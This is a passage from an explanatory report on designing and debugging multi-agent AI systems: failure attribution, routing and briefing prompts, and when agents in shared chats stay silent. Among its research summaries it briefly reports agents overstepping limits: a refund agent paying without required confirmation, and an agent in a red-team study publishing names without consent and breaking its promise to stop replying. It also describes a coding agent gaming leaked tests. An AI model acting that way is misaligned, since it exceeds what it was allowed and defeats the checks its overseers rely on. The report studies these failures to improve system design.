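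The orchestrator's high share may also come partly from its job. Zhu and colleagues observed that an orchestrator can often recover from a specialist's mistake, for example by noticing a strange result and rearranging the remaining work. The run then doesn't fail because of that mistake. But if the orchestrator loses track of the task while trying to recover, the run fails, and the failure may look like the orchestrator's even though a specialist made the first mistake.

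Percentages of failures can also sound more alarming than percentages of runs. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 58% of the collected runs failed. If orchestrators and planners caused 18 to 29% of those failures, they caused roughly 10 to 17% of all runs to fail.

Neither study separates routing from planning. Chen and colleagues mention choosing the wrong agent as one orchestrator mistake, along with poorly dividing the task and coordinating the work. The examples in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* are mostly about planning, such as failing to reconcile conflicting reports or losing track of progress and repeating steps. Both shares are therefore upper limits on the share of failures that began with a wrong choice of agent, and the true share could be much lower.

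Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues says more about which agents acted. They generated 679 tasks for an orchestrator with seven specialist agents and compared the sequence of agents that it called with the best sequence. Their score rests on the longest series of calls that appears in the same order in both. Suppose the best sequence is billing, then refunds, and the orchestrator calls billing, closure, refunds. Two calls match. On the usual definition of such a score, precision is 2/3, because one of the three calls was unnecessary, and recall is 2/2, because no required call is missing. The combined score is

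F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

An unintended activation lowers precision and a missed one lowers recall. Among three models from 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 85.4 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.3 and GPT-5 only 33.3. But with Claude as orchestrator, the system completed just 29.3% of the tasks, so most of its failures probably had a cause other than a wrong sequence of agents. The score doesn't isolate unintended activation, because it combines extra, missing and misplaced calls. It could also penalise a different sequence that would have worked.

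### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one after which failure is inevitable:

*t\** = the smallest *t* such that every possible continuation after step *t* ends in failure

The responsible agent is whichever one acted at step *t\**. Taken literally, this definition would rarely make any agent responsible until late in a run, because a lucky continuation could nearly always save it. The researchers therefore add a rule that if a later agent has the explicit job of catching a mistake, the run still counts as recoverable until that agent fails to catch it. When one agent invents a fact and a checking agent lets it through, the checking agent is responsible.

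In a support system where billing must confirm a duplicate charge before the refund agent pays, the trace of a failed run might read as follows:

1. The orchestrator sends the complaint straight to the refund agent.
2. The refund agent pays back the second charge. Its instructions require billing's confirmation first, but it doesn't look for one.
3. The orchestrator calls billing, which finds the duplicate and credits the customer again.
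4. The orchestrator tells the customer that the problem is solved.

To attribute this failure, an investigator first establishes what should have happened, which is one repayment instead of two, and then lists the steps that contain a mistake, here steps 1, 2 and possibly 3. For each, the investigator asks whether a later agent was supposed to catch the mistake. The refund agent should have caught the mistake in step 1, so step 1 isn't decisive. If billing had instructions to look for earlier refunds, the decisive step is 3 and billing is responsible. Otherwise, it is step 2 and the refund agent is responsible.

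The last stage is to test the diagnosis by rerunning the system from the suspected step with a corrected output. If the refund agent declines to pay and the customer then receives a single repayment, that supports the diagnosis. One successful rerun isn't proof, because a model can respond differently to the same input. For this reason, *Who is Introducing the Failure?* replays a failed task many times and compares the resulting traces statistically.

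The orchestrator isn't blamed in either version, although its choice in step 1 caused the unintended activation. An annotator using the two classes in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* could reasonably call the same run a routing error and blame the orchestrator. Under the responsibility rule, the orchestrator can also be at fault for a mistake that began with a specialist, as when billing misreads an invoice and the orchestrator has the job of checking its answer. The two rules can therefore produce different shares from identical traces, but these examples don't show which rule would blame the orchestrator more often overall.

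Attribution also depends on what counts as a step, because under the definition only a component that acts can be at fault. Magentic-One's orchestrator writes messages, so it can be at fault. A fallback in ordinary code, such as the one that returns the previous speaker in AutoGen, may never appear as a step, and the investigator would then blame the agent that the fallback activated.

Experts don't always agree on the answer. In the first round of labelling for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

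### How often automatic attribution is right

Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models instead. The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with the agent and step responsible. Chen and colleagues report that automatic methods using the same model they used identified the right agent in 51.1 to 54.3% of these runs, but the right step in only 12.5 to 13.5%.

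Finding the cause of a failure is hard partly because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not its instructions or the messages it had received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the runs, even a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from such a record. A developer diagnosing a routing error, for example, can't tell why the selector returned `closure_agent` unless the trace includes the agent descriptions and the conversation that the selector read.

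Their own 2026 benchmark, TraceElephant, consists of the 220 failed runs with all their inputs, and software to rerun them. They tried five methods. Three give the trace to a model, either all at once, step by step, or by repeatedly halving the section to search. In the other two, an agent searches the trace with tools, and one of these agents can also rerun the system to test possible explanations. The table shows each method's average accuracy over the three systems when it was given the correct result of the task and, in brackets, when it wasn't.

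| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 62.2% (58.0%) | 28.1% (22.7%) |
| Step by step | 60.9% (54.0%) | 16.7% (12.5%) |
| Repeated halving | 38.9% (37.4%) | 12.9% (9.1%) |
| Agent that searches the trace | 65.9% (59.1%) | 30.3% (26.1%) |
| Agent that can also rerun the system | 66.7% (60.6%) | 33.3% (27.6%) |

Even the best method missed the decisive step two times out of three. Full records help. When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, the searching agent's accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for the responsible agent and from 30% to 17% for the step. The paper's headline improvement of 76% is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. Rerunning the system added only three percentage points for the step and less than one for the agent.

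Routing mistakes may be especially hard to find. Magentic-One's failures cluster in the early steps, and Chen and colleagues link this pattern to the orchestrator's initial planning and routing. When the decisive step fell in the early part of a run, automatic attribution found it 8% of the time, compared with 52% when it fell in the late part. An early mistake may have no visible effect until much later, after other agents have built on it.

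A developer who has written down the authorised set for each step can check for unintended activations without any of these methods. Ordinary code can compare that set with the agents that acted, in successful runs as well as failed ones. In the refund example, this check would flag step 1, whichever agent an investigator later blamed for the double payment.

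## Writing the prompts that choose and brief agents

A designer who decides that billing should handle double charges must also give that rule to the model that selects agents, usually by writing it into a prompt. The selected agent needs a prompt too, because its only information about the task comes from its instructions and whatever part of the conversation it receives.

### Why developers rely on prompts

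Prompts became a main way to get routing right because the models that route tasks read natural language. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can define a custom subagent, such as a security reviewer, and describe its job. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, the main agent then delegates to it automatically whenever a task matches the description. If the wrong tasks match, the developer rewrites the description.

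A designer also can't list every request in advance. A rule in code that sends every message containing "close my account" to the closure agent would misroute the customer with the double charge and miss one who writes "I want out". The sentence "Choose closure only if the customer is asking for it" covers both cases, provided the model interprets it correctly. Anthropic used agents in its research system for a similar reason. The steps of a research task depend on what earlier searches find, so its engineers couldn't hardcode them.

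Text is quick to change as well. A support manager who can't program can still read a description, see that it is wrong and suggest a better one. But Anthropic's engineers found that small changes to the lead agent could alter its subagents' behavior in unexpected ways. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) also warns that routers built on language models have their own failure modes, and that when a router misclassifies an event, the system fails silently instead of crashing. So a manager who makes a description worse may not find out until customers complain.

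### Anthropic's research system and its later guidance

In early versions of Anthropic's research system, agents started 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted one another with updates. In its June 2025 account, Anthropic calls prompt engineering its "primary lever" for correcting this behaviour. To see what needed correcting, the engineers simulated the system with its exact prompts and tools and watched the agents work step by step.

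One problem was that the lead agent wrote vague briefs. Given an instruction like "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers changed the lead agent's prompt to have it give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

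Anthropic's engineers also wrote rules for matching effort to the query. Simple fact-finding needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents with clearly divided responsibilities. Anthropic nevertheless describes its approach as teaching good heuristics instead of rigid rules, backed by explicit guardrails. The account doesn't give the number of surplus subagents before and after these changes, so it is better evidence of what the engineers tried than of how well each rule worked.

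By January 2026, Anthropic was advising many developers not to build multi-agent systems. Its *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* describes teams that spent months on elaborate designs, then found that better prompting of a single agent worked equally well. A support company could give one agent the tools for all four jobs. That agent could still use the wrong tool, but the company would have no routing step that could fail and fewer prompts to maintain.

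Newer models have also changed what the prompts need to correct. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.6 has "a strong predilection for subagents" and may start one to explore code when a plain text search would be faster. It suggests telling the model when subagents are warranted, for example when tasks can run in parallel, and when it should do the work itself. It also recommends toning down instructions written for less responsive models. "If in doubt, use [tool]" now leads to overuse, and "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." should become "Use this tool when...". Many systems present handoffs to the model as tools, so the advice probably applies to them too, for example to a closure handoff marked "CRITICAL: use whenever a customer mentions leaving".

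Claude Opus 5 delegates even more readily than its predecessors. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends either explicit guidance on when to delegate or a fixed cap on the number of agents, enforced by the software. A later edition of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* doesn't list delegation among the differences between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so the advice may well apply to the newer model too.

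Some old instructions may no longer be necessary. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This suggests rereading a routing prompt whenever the model behind it changes, though coding evaluations don't show that a support company could cut its routing rules by the same amount.

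### Wording-driven discovery

An agent may fail to contact a specialist because nothing in the task's wording prompts it to. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* reports on more than 2,500 runs in which agents with private files could look one another up in a directory. In the legal scenarios, a lead agent had to prepare a document with the help of two to four specialists who held some of the material. The study varied whether the task named the specialist holding a missing file. Naming the specialist prompted the lead agents to send messages, but without the name they often contacted nobody, even though they had the full directory. The study calls this "wording-driven discovery".

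One lead agent, preparing a notice for a lawsuit, contacted none of its four specialists because they had "no role in this deliverable". Another drafted a document without a commitment letter that it could have obtained by messaging the communications analyst. These runs still scored 0.75 and 0.74 out of 1, so a designer looking only at scores could miss the problem. In another run, the lead agent asked for missing files even though the task didn't name the specialist who had them. The assignment's wording still provided a clue, because it mentioned eight attached documents and the agent had only four.

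In the support system, a customer who writes "I was charged twice" mentions neither the billing agent nor the charge records. The orchestrator might apologise and answer without consulting billing, which would be a missed activation. Listing the billing agent's abilities may not prevent this, because the directory in the study already described what each agent could do. A direct instruction such as "Before answering a question about a charge, get the charge records from billing" would be closer to the wording that worked.

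The study is weaker evidence about unintended activation because it doesn't measure how often a lead agent contacted a specialist it didn't need. It therefore can't show that mentioning account closure would bring in the closure agent. The researchers claim only that these failures occur, and give no general rates. They suggest changing the models or the protocol agents use to communicate, so they don't regard better wording as the main remedy.

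### Drafting the routing prompt

Before writing anything, the designer needs a set of typical requests and the authorised set for each. The drafting then has five steps:

1. Describe what each agent does and, where another agent could be mistaken for it, which requests belong elsewhere.
2. Write a rule for requests that fit more than one description.
3. Give the selector a way to choose no agent.
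4. Fix the exact form of the selector's answer.
5. Write a brief for the selected agent that states the task, its limits and what to hand back.

A vague routing prompt for the support system might read:

```
You are a helpful support coordinator. Read the conversation
and pick the best agent to respond.

billing: Handles payment problems.
refunds: Handles customers who are owed money.
technical: Fixes things that don't work.
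closure: Handles customers who want to close their account.
```

A more precise version, for a company in which the refunds agent deals only with returned and cancelled orders, might read:

```
Choose the agent that should work on the customer's latest
request.

billing: Checks charges and invoices and corrects mistakes in
them, such as a duplicate charge.
refunds: Pays customers back for returned or cancelled orders.
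Disputed charges go to billing.
technical: Finds and fixes faults in the app. Wrong charges go
to billing.
closure: Closes an account at the customer's request. If the
customer threatens to leave over a problem, choose the agent
for that problem.

If the customer asks for several things, choose the agent for
the one that has to happen first. Closing an account always
comes last.

If no description fits, if the request is unclear, or if it has
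already been dealt with, choose none.

Example: "If the app crashes again, I'm leaving" is for technical.
Example: "Cancel my account, I've found something cheaper" is for
closure.

Reply with one of these names and nothing else: billing, refunds,
technical, closure, none.
```

The opening line now refers to who should do the work instead of who should respond, because a polite reply from the closure agent would count as a response. It also specifies the latest request, because the conversation may contain an older one that an agent has already handled.

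The vague descriptions all fit the customer who was charged twice. In the precise version, the billing agent's description includes duplicate charges, and the refunds and technical agents' descriptions state that such cases belong to billing. The closure agent's description distinguishes a request to close an account from a threat to leave.

These exclusions specify where a request should go, not only where it shouldn't. This follows Anthropic's advice to tell a model what to do, but that advice is about formatting answers, so applying it to routing is an extrapolation. Anthropic's sample routing prompt has no exclusions. It assigns "email sequences" to a marketing agent and "notifications" to a messaging agent, so a request to email customers about a price change could go to either. None of Anthropic's guides compares descriptions with and without exclusions, so the case for exclusions rests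 on reasoning about examples like this one.

The rule for overlaps covers a customer who writes, "Refund the second charge and then close my account." The customer has authorised both billing and closure, but in that order, because a closed account may be harder to correct and may be impossible to reopen. A designer who wants agents to run at the same time would need a different rule and an answer format that accepts several agent names.

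Without a `none` option, the selector has to pick a specialist even when no specialist should act, for example after billing has removed the charge. The software also has to recognise `none`. AutoGen's selector expects an agent's name, so it would treat `none` as a failed selection, and its fallback could activate an agent anyway. The developer therefore needs a function that ends the run when the selector returns `none`, and a person to check whether the customer still needs help.

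The last line lets ordinary code check the answer against a short list of permitted words. An explanation that names two agents would fail this check, and the code could stop instead of picking one.

The examples show the model that similar words can call for different agents. Anthropic recommends three to five examples that cover unusual cases, so this prompt could use a few more. The examples omit the double-charge message so that a designer can test the prompt with it without giving the model the answer.

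In a system with handoffs, each specialist's description would go in the description of a handoff tool, and the rule for overlaps would go in the triage agent's system prompt. The triage agent can then answer the customer or ask a question instead of choosing a specialist.

### Descriptions that keep growing

The precise prompt is more than three times as long as the vague one, and it will keep growing if the company adds agents. *3 Signs You’ve Outgrown a Single Agent*, an article by Salesforce, which sells the agent-building platform Agentforce, claims that a router makes more mistakes as its block of descriptions grows, so that "a billing question ends up in returns", and that rewording the descriptions never fully solves the problem. The article adds that in Salesforce's internal testing, results most often got worse with more than seven subagents.

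This claim comes from Salesforce, in an article that recommends the company's own product as a remedy. Salesforce publishes no data with it and doesn't describe the tests. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* offers some support, reporting that adding agents to a growing team frequently disrupted routing that had worked before. But eight of the study's fifteen authors list Salesforce as an affiliation, so it isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic similarly observes that agents often struggle to choose between tools once they have 20 or more.

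Salesforce's account also leaves open whether the errors come from the length of the agents' descriptions or from overlaps between them. Four agents form six pairs whose jobs could overlap, and seven form 21. Adding exclusions should help if overlap is the cause, but could make the problem worse if length is the cause, because they add text. A designer could test this by adding descriptions of clearly unrelated agents and checking whether billing complaints still reach the billing agent.

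As a remedy, Salesforce proposes a top-level agent that routes requests to specialised agents, each with a smaller set of subagents. Each selector then chooses from a shorter list, but a request may need two selections. If each selection is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, both are right only about 90% of the time.

### Briefing the selected agent

Suppose the orchestrator has correctly chosen billing. A vague brief might read:

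```
The customer is angry about billing and threatening to leave.
Please sort it out. Do NOT close the account.
```

A more precise brief would be:

```
Task: The customer reports a double charge. Find out whether two
charges on this account are for the same purchase. If they are,
reverse the later one.
Sources: Take dates and amounts from the charge records, not from
the customer's message.
Limits: Reverse one charge at most. If the charges are for
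different purchases, or if there are more than two, change nothing.
Handoff: Report what you found and the number and amount of any
charge you reversed. The orchestrator will reply to the customer.
```

"Sort it out" could mean a discount, an apology or a refund. The new task gives the billing agent a finding to check and a single action that depends on the result. The line on sources matters because the customer may be wrong about the amount or have made two purchases.

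The limits cover cases where the obvious action would be wrong, and they are easy to lose when one agent passes work to another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* reports that delegated tasks often dropped, narrowed or broadened restrictions such as price ceilings and approval requirements. If company policy is "reverse one charge at most", the developer can have code insert that sentence into every billing brief, so the orchestrator doesn't have to remember or rephrase it.

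The handoff line requires the billing agent to report any reversal in its message, since the other agents may not see its tool calls. It also makes the orchestrator responsible for writing to the customer, so the brief can omit her threat to leave.

The precise brief also drops "Do NOT close the account". The billing agent only checks charges and has no reason to consider closing anything, so the prohibition just introduces the idea. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) identifies such needless prohibitions as a recurring fault in prompts that models write for other agents, and compares them to telling someone not to think about elephants. The paper doesn't count how often the fault occurs or test whether it makes the forbidden action more likely. A prohibition makes more sense when the agent is known to do the thing in question. For instance, Anthropic had observed a habit of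 delegating work that could be finished in a few tool calls, and its sample prompt for Opus 5 tells the model not to do this.

### When a model writes the briefs

An orchestrator often writes its briefs during the run, when no designer can check them. The PerspectiveGap benchmark tests how well models write such briefs. Its 110 scenarios come from fields such as medicine, tax and software, and each has two to six agents and 7 to 13 pieces of information in shuffled order. The model has to give each agent exactly the pieces it needs. One piece is a distractor, such as a tip on writing prompts, which may help the model writing the briefs but is useless to the agents receiving them. The paper's example, a tip on naming tags consistently, appears almost word for word in Anthropic's prompting guide.

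Sun and colleagues gave each scenario to 33 commercial models in two forms. In one, the model only listed which pieces each agent should receive. In the other, it wrote the prompts, and a program checked them for distinctive phrases from each piece. The program agreed with human labels in 712 of 716 cases. The researchers ran each form with the pieces in two shuffled orders, for 14,520 evaluations. A model passed a scenario only if every agent received all the pieces it needed and no others.

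| Model | Listing the pieces | Writing the prompts | Combined pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.6% | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Mean of all 33 models | | | 17.2% |

These rates are low partly because a single mistake fails the whole scenario. A model that places each of ten difficult pieces correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all ten right only 60% of the time. The researchers also calculated a score that gives partial credit:

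score = (correct placements − extra placements − missing placements) / required placements

The lowest possible score is zero. If a scenario requires 20 placements and a model misses one and adds one, it scores (19 − 1 − 1)/20 = 85% but doesn't pass. When listing the pieces, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both averaged 85.4% on this measure, although DeepSeek's pass rate was twice as high. Opus gave agents the distractor more often, which is enough to fail a scenario but might do little harm in practice.

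Other misplaced pieces could do more harm. When listing the pieces, the models made an average of 2.2 unneeded placements per scenario, which the paper expresses as a leakage rate of 217.9%. GPT-5.5 made about one for every two scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro made half as many as GPT-5.5 but left out over a third of the pieces that agents needed, so a low leakage rate alone doesn't mean the briefs are good. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that receives the private tests meant for its reviewer and can then write code to pass those tests instead of solving the problem. The corresponding mistake in the support system would be sending the closure agent's instructions to billing.

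Models also mixed up which agent was responsible for which file and left out background that several agents needed. In the simplest arrangement, where one agent produces work and another reviews it, the producing agent didn't get the shared background 39% of the time. Models also put instructions where the agent couldn't see them in time. For example, a model might put the instruction to read a file inside that file.

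Common remedies had mixed results. Sun and colleagues gave three smaller models a worked example. Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate rose by 80 percentage points in scenarios with two agents and by 30 points with three, but little or not at all with five. The other two models never passed, with or without the example. Pass rates didn't rise when these models first had to write out what each agent needed and why. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.5 passed 63.3% of a set of 30 scenarios at medium reasoning effort and 53.3% at both low and high effort.

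Letting an orchestrator write briefs that nobody inspects would therefore be risky. Models may be better at repairing a prompt when they can see how it failed. Anthropic had an agent try a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description, and later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. A developer could have a person write a template for the brief, let the orchestrator fill in the details of each case, and use a model to suggest changes to the template after a failure.

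PerspectiveGap has limits as evidence about real systems. The researchers decided which agent needed which piece without checking whether outsiders would agree, and their scoring program can mark down a good paraphrase. The scenarios don't include routers, so the scores cover briefing agents but not choosing them. The models tested don't include Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, which may do better. Most importantly, the benchmark scores only the text of the prompts. No agent acts on them, so the results don't show whether a billing agent that received the closure agent's instructions would ignore them or offer to close the customer's account.

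## Telling agents in a shared conversation when to stay silent

Suppose the support company drops its selector and puts all four specialists in one chat channel with the customer, where every message prompts every agent. When the customer complains about the double charge, only the billing agent should answer, but each agent has to decide for itself whether to reply.

Deciding whether to speak is harder in a group. When one of two speakers finishes, the other is obviously next, but *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) points out that in a group, several people may be able to take the turn.

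### Why an agent needs a way to say nothing

A language model returns text whenever software calls it, and simple chat software posts whatever comes back. If the closure agent writes "I'll leave this one to billing", the customer sees it. The reply counts as an unintended activation, even though the agent was right about who should act.

Training makes the problem worse. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi et al., 2026) argues that developers train models to produce the best possible response to a prompt, which assumes that someone always wants a response.

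An agent's promise to stay silent may not keep it silent. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents running on OpenClaw. One researcher, angry that an agent called Ash had published names without consent, pressed it to leave the chat server. Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but replied again whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to filter incoming messages or stop processing them. Shapira and colleagues conclude that without a mute function, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed in this case.

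OpenClaw does let agents stay silent during its periodic check-ins, when the software wakes an agent to see whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the agent writes `HEARTBEAT_OK`, and the software discards the message. As with the selector's `none`, a developer who uses such a marker in a group chat has to make the software recognise it even when a model adds a sentence after it.

### Four ways to make silence possible

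A marker like this is called a silent token. The model writes it to mean "no reply", and the software doesn't post it. Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025), in *DiscussLLM*, trained a model to use one. Few conversations exist in which an assistant mostly stays quiet, so they generated some with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. For each of a set of questions from Yahoo Answers, Llama invented a group of people who might discuss it, then wrote a discussion in which exactly one remark gives the assistant a reason to speak. In one example, two people trace the American emergency number 911 to the Titanic, and the assistant corrects them.

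The researchers then fine-tuned the same model, training it further on these discussions to write the assistant's contribution at the right point and a greater-than sign everywhere else. On test turns that called for silence, the fine-tuned model wrote the greater-than sign 96.59% of the time, compared with 81.72% for the original model with only a prompt. This score leaves out the turns on which the assistant should have spoken, so a model that never spoke would score 100%.

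A separate model can also decide whether an agent should reply. Patel and colleagues tried a small classifier that reads the conversation and calls the large model only when it predicts that a reply is needed. It was right on 93.18% of the turns that called for silence, slightly worse than the single fine-tuned model, but it took about a fifth of the time per turn and a thirtieth of the memory. Those savings could matter in a channel where four agents must each decide whether to answer every message and should usually stay silent.

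In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) used a language model to decide when an agent should speak or stay silent. Their agent played Mafia, a party game in which players discuss whom to vote out and look suspicious if they talk too much or too little. A scheduler chose whether to send a message or wait, and a generator wrote the message only if the scheduler chose to send. The scheduler's prompt encouraged the agent to speak whenever it had sent less than its equal share of the messages (1/*n* for *n* active players) and told it to listen whenever it had sent more. Over 21 games, the agent averaged 4.28 messages per daytime discussion, close to the human players' 4.54.

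An equal share of the messages is a sensible target in a party game but not in customer support. With four agents and a customer in the channel, the rule would push the closure agent to speak whenever it had sent less than a fifth of the messages, even though it should stay silent in most conversations.

A simpler design lets an agent reply only when someone names it. Ordinary code can enforce this by prompting an agent only if its name appears in the message. This can work well between agents, because the developer can require them to name whichever agent should act next. But customers don't know the agents' names, so the complaint about the double charge would reach no agent unless the developer made one the default.

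A message can also name an agent without addressing it. "The billing agent has already fixed this" mentions the billing agent but doesn't ask it to do anything. Models are still worse than people at working out whom a speaker is addressing. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) found that a model with access to sound and video did better on meetings than text-only models, but remained below human performance.

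It is unclear how many useful replies a naming rule would block. In the dataset that Nama and colleagues built, only 13.8% of the assistant's contributions answered a request by name. But a model wrote these conversations too, and it was prompted not to have people address the assistant explicitly unless a follow-up required it. The figure is low partly because of that instruction, so it is weak evidence about real chats.

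In the remaining design, the agent drafts a message privately and scores it before deciding whether to post. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* introduced this approach. Its agent keeps forming thoughts during the conversation and speaks when its motivation to express one is strong enough. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, adapted the approach to Werewolf, a game similar to Mafia. A model rates each thought from 1 to 5 for qualities such as relevance, timing and the risk of giving away a secret. The agent generally needs a score of 4.0 to speak when no particular player is due to reply, and 4.3 when another player is. If someone has addressed the agent, it voices its best thought regardless of the score.

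A higher bar for interrupting seems well suited to the support channel, but the evidence for the method is weak. Ten people rated recorded games and on average scored the new system slightly above a simpler one that considered only whose turn it was, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four raters preferred the simpler system and three preferred the new one. Their most frequent complaint about the new system was that players ignored direct questions. Tanaka and colleagues suspect that the agents were too slow because each decision took five model calls instead of two. If they are right, the mechanism meant to prevent unwanted replies also made agents miss questions they should have answered.

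### What deployed agents are told

Many developers rely on written instructions instead. OpenClaw gives each agent a default file of operating rules, which *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints. The file's section "Know When to Speak!" covers group chats in which the agent receives every message. Some of its conditions are specific enough to check against a trace, but others are matters of taste.

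| Firm conditions | Matters of taste |
|---|---|
| Reply if someone mentions you or asks you a question | Reply if you can add "genuine value" |
| Summarise if someone asks you to | Reply if "something witty/funny fits naturally" |
| Stay silent if someone has already answered | Stay silent if the conversation is "flowing fine without you" |
| Don't reply to the same message several times | Stay silent if a message "would interrupt the vibe" |

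The conditions in the right-hand column suit an assistant among friends, which is the comparison the instructions use, but they would give agents in the support channel little guidance. A closure agent could easily conclude that a cancellation form adds "genuine value" for a customer who is threatening to leave. The firm conditions are more useful, but they can conflict, for example when a customer asks the refund agent a question that billing has just answered. They also don't specify which agent is responsible for what.

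A firmer instruction for the closure agent might read:

```
You receive every message in this channel. Most are not for you.

Reply only if the customer has asked to close their account and
no other agent is still working on a request from this customer.
A threat to leave is not a request to close the account.

In every other case, write NO_REPLY and nothing else. Do not
greet, agree, apologise or say that another agent will help.
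```

The list bans courtesies because an agent with no work to do can still post just to be polite. Nobody has tested this wording, and it depends on the closure agent recognising whether another agent has finished.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether different operating rules changed behaviour. They ran thirteen agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, with about 400 sessions each. Four agents received extra rules at the end of the default file. Two had permission to act freely and were advised that it is "better to engage than stay silent". The other two were told to be cautious and not to act when in doubt. Within each pair, one agent kept its memory between sessions and the other didn't.

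The effects were modest. The four agents averaged 66 to 93 words per message, compared with 92 for an agent with the default rules. A free-acting agent asked far more questions than the others. One of the cautious agents posted in the most communities, eleven. Changing the file that describes an agent's personality had a much larger effect, with averages ranging from 9 to 261 words per message.

These results don't show whether the rules made agents stay silent, because the researchers didn't measure how often they did. The study would have been a poor test even with that measurement, because all thirteen agents shared a checklist that included commenting on posts in every session. The cautious agents therefore had a vague instruction to hold back and a specific instruction to speak. The researchers also left "Know When to Speak!" unchanged, and they used only one agent for each combination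 of rules, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Developers can still learn from the set-up to check an agent's other instructions for orders to contribute before adding a silence rule.

### Fewer interruptions, more missed replies

An agent can also stay silent when it should speak. In *Speak for Me*, Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026) studied agents that attend meetings for people who can't be there. They used records of 137 meetings in which four people played a team designing a remote control. They picked out 1,126 points made by individual participants and replayed each conversation to an agent standing in for the person who had made the point. The agent had a profile of that person and a briefing, but couldn't see what the person went on to say. The researchers then checked whether the agent made the same point within a few turns.

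A GPT-4o agent steered only by a prompt stayed silent on 51.4% of these occasions, made the right point on 26.1%, and spoke but earned no credit on 22.5%. Such agents tended to respond when someone called the participant's name and to miss less direct openings. At one meeting, somebody asked whether there were lights beneath the buttons, and the agent said nothing even though the absent designer's briefing covered the lights.

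Khan and colleagues then built a system that keeps a separate record of the meeting, including the current topic, open questions, points already covered and who has the floor. The agent's rate of silence fell to 2.5%, and it made the right point 52.2% of the time. But the share of attempts that earned no credit doubled to 45.3%. In these attempts, the agent made a different point, left out part of the right one, made it too late or strayed off topic.

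These uncredited attempts are not the same as unintended activations. The meeting study included only occasions when the participant had something to contribute, so its results don't show how often the agent would have spoken when it should have stayed silent. *DiscussLLM* has the opposite gap, since its score covers only turns that called for silence. An agent that never spoke would get a perfect *DiscussLLM* score and miss every occasion in the meeting study. Making a silence rule stricter reduces unintended activations but increases missed ones.

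Nama and colleagues measured both errors on the same conversations. They define two rates:

false interruption rate = wrong replies / turns that called for silence

missed intervention rate = wrong silences / turns that called for a reply

They tested Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt alone, after fine-tuning, and after further reinforcement learning with a reward that weighted the two errors differently. The last column of the table applies their results to the support channel. If each of three unwanted agents independently interrupts with probability *f*, the chance that at least one interrupts is 1 − (1 − *f*)³.

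| Llama 3.1 8B | False interruptions | Missed replies | At least one of three agents interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 73.1% | 12.8% | 98% |
| Fine-tuned | 4.4% | 52.1% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 18.6% | 54% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the interruptions, but the model then missed more than half of the turns on which it should have spoken. Only about 14% of the turns in the dataset called for a reply, so a model can be right most of the time by defaulting to silence. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the missed replies but caused five times as many interruptions. The last column is only an illustration, because the study had one assistant among people, and agents running on the same model would probably make some of their mistakes on the same turns. It still shows why an error rate that is tolerable for one agent may be too high for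 a channel with many agents.

The prompt in this test included the instruction to "exercise restraint", but Llama interrupted on nearly three quarters of the turns that called for silence. Results with the same prompt varied widely between models. Qwen3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, interrupted 89.7% of the time, while the larger Qwen3 8B never spoke. The models in the study are small or fairly old, and newer ones may follow such a prompt better. But a silence rule, like a routing prompt, needs rechecking whenever the model changes.

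How strict the rule should be depends on the cost of each error. Let *p* be the probability that a reply is wanted, *c* the cost of an unwanted reply and *m* the cost of a missed one. Speaking is better when the expected cost of silence, *pm*, exceeds the expected cost of speaking, (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

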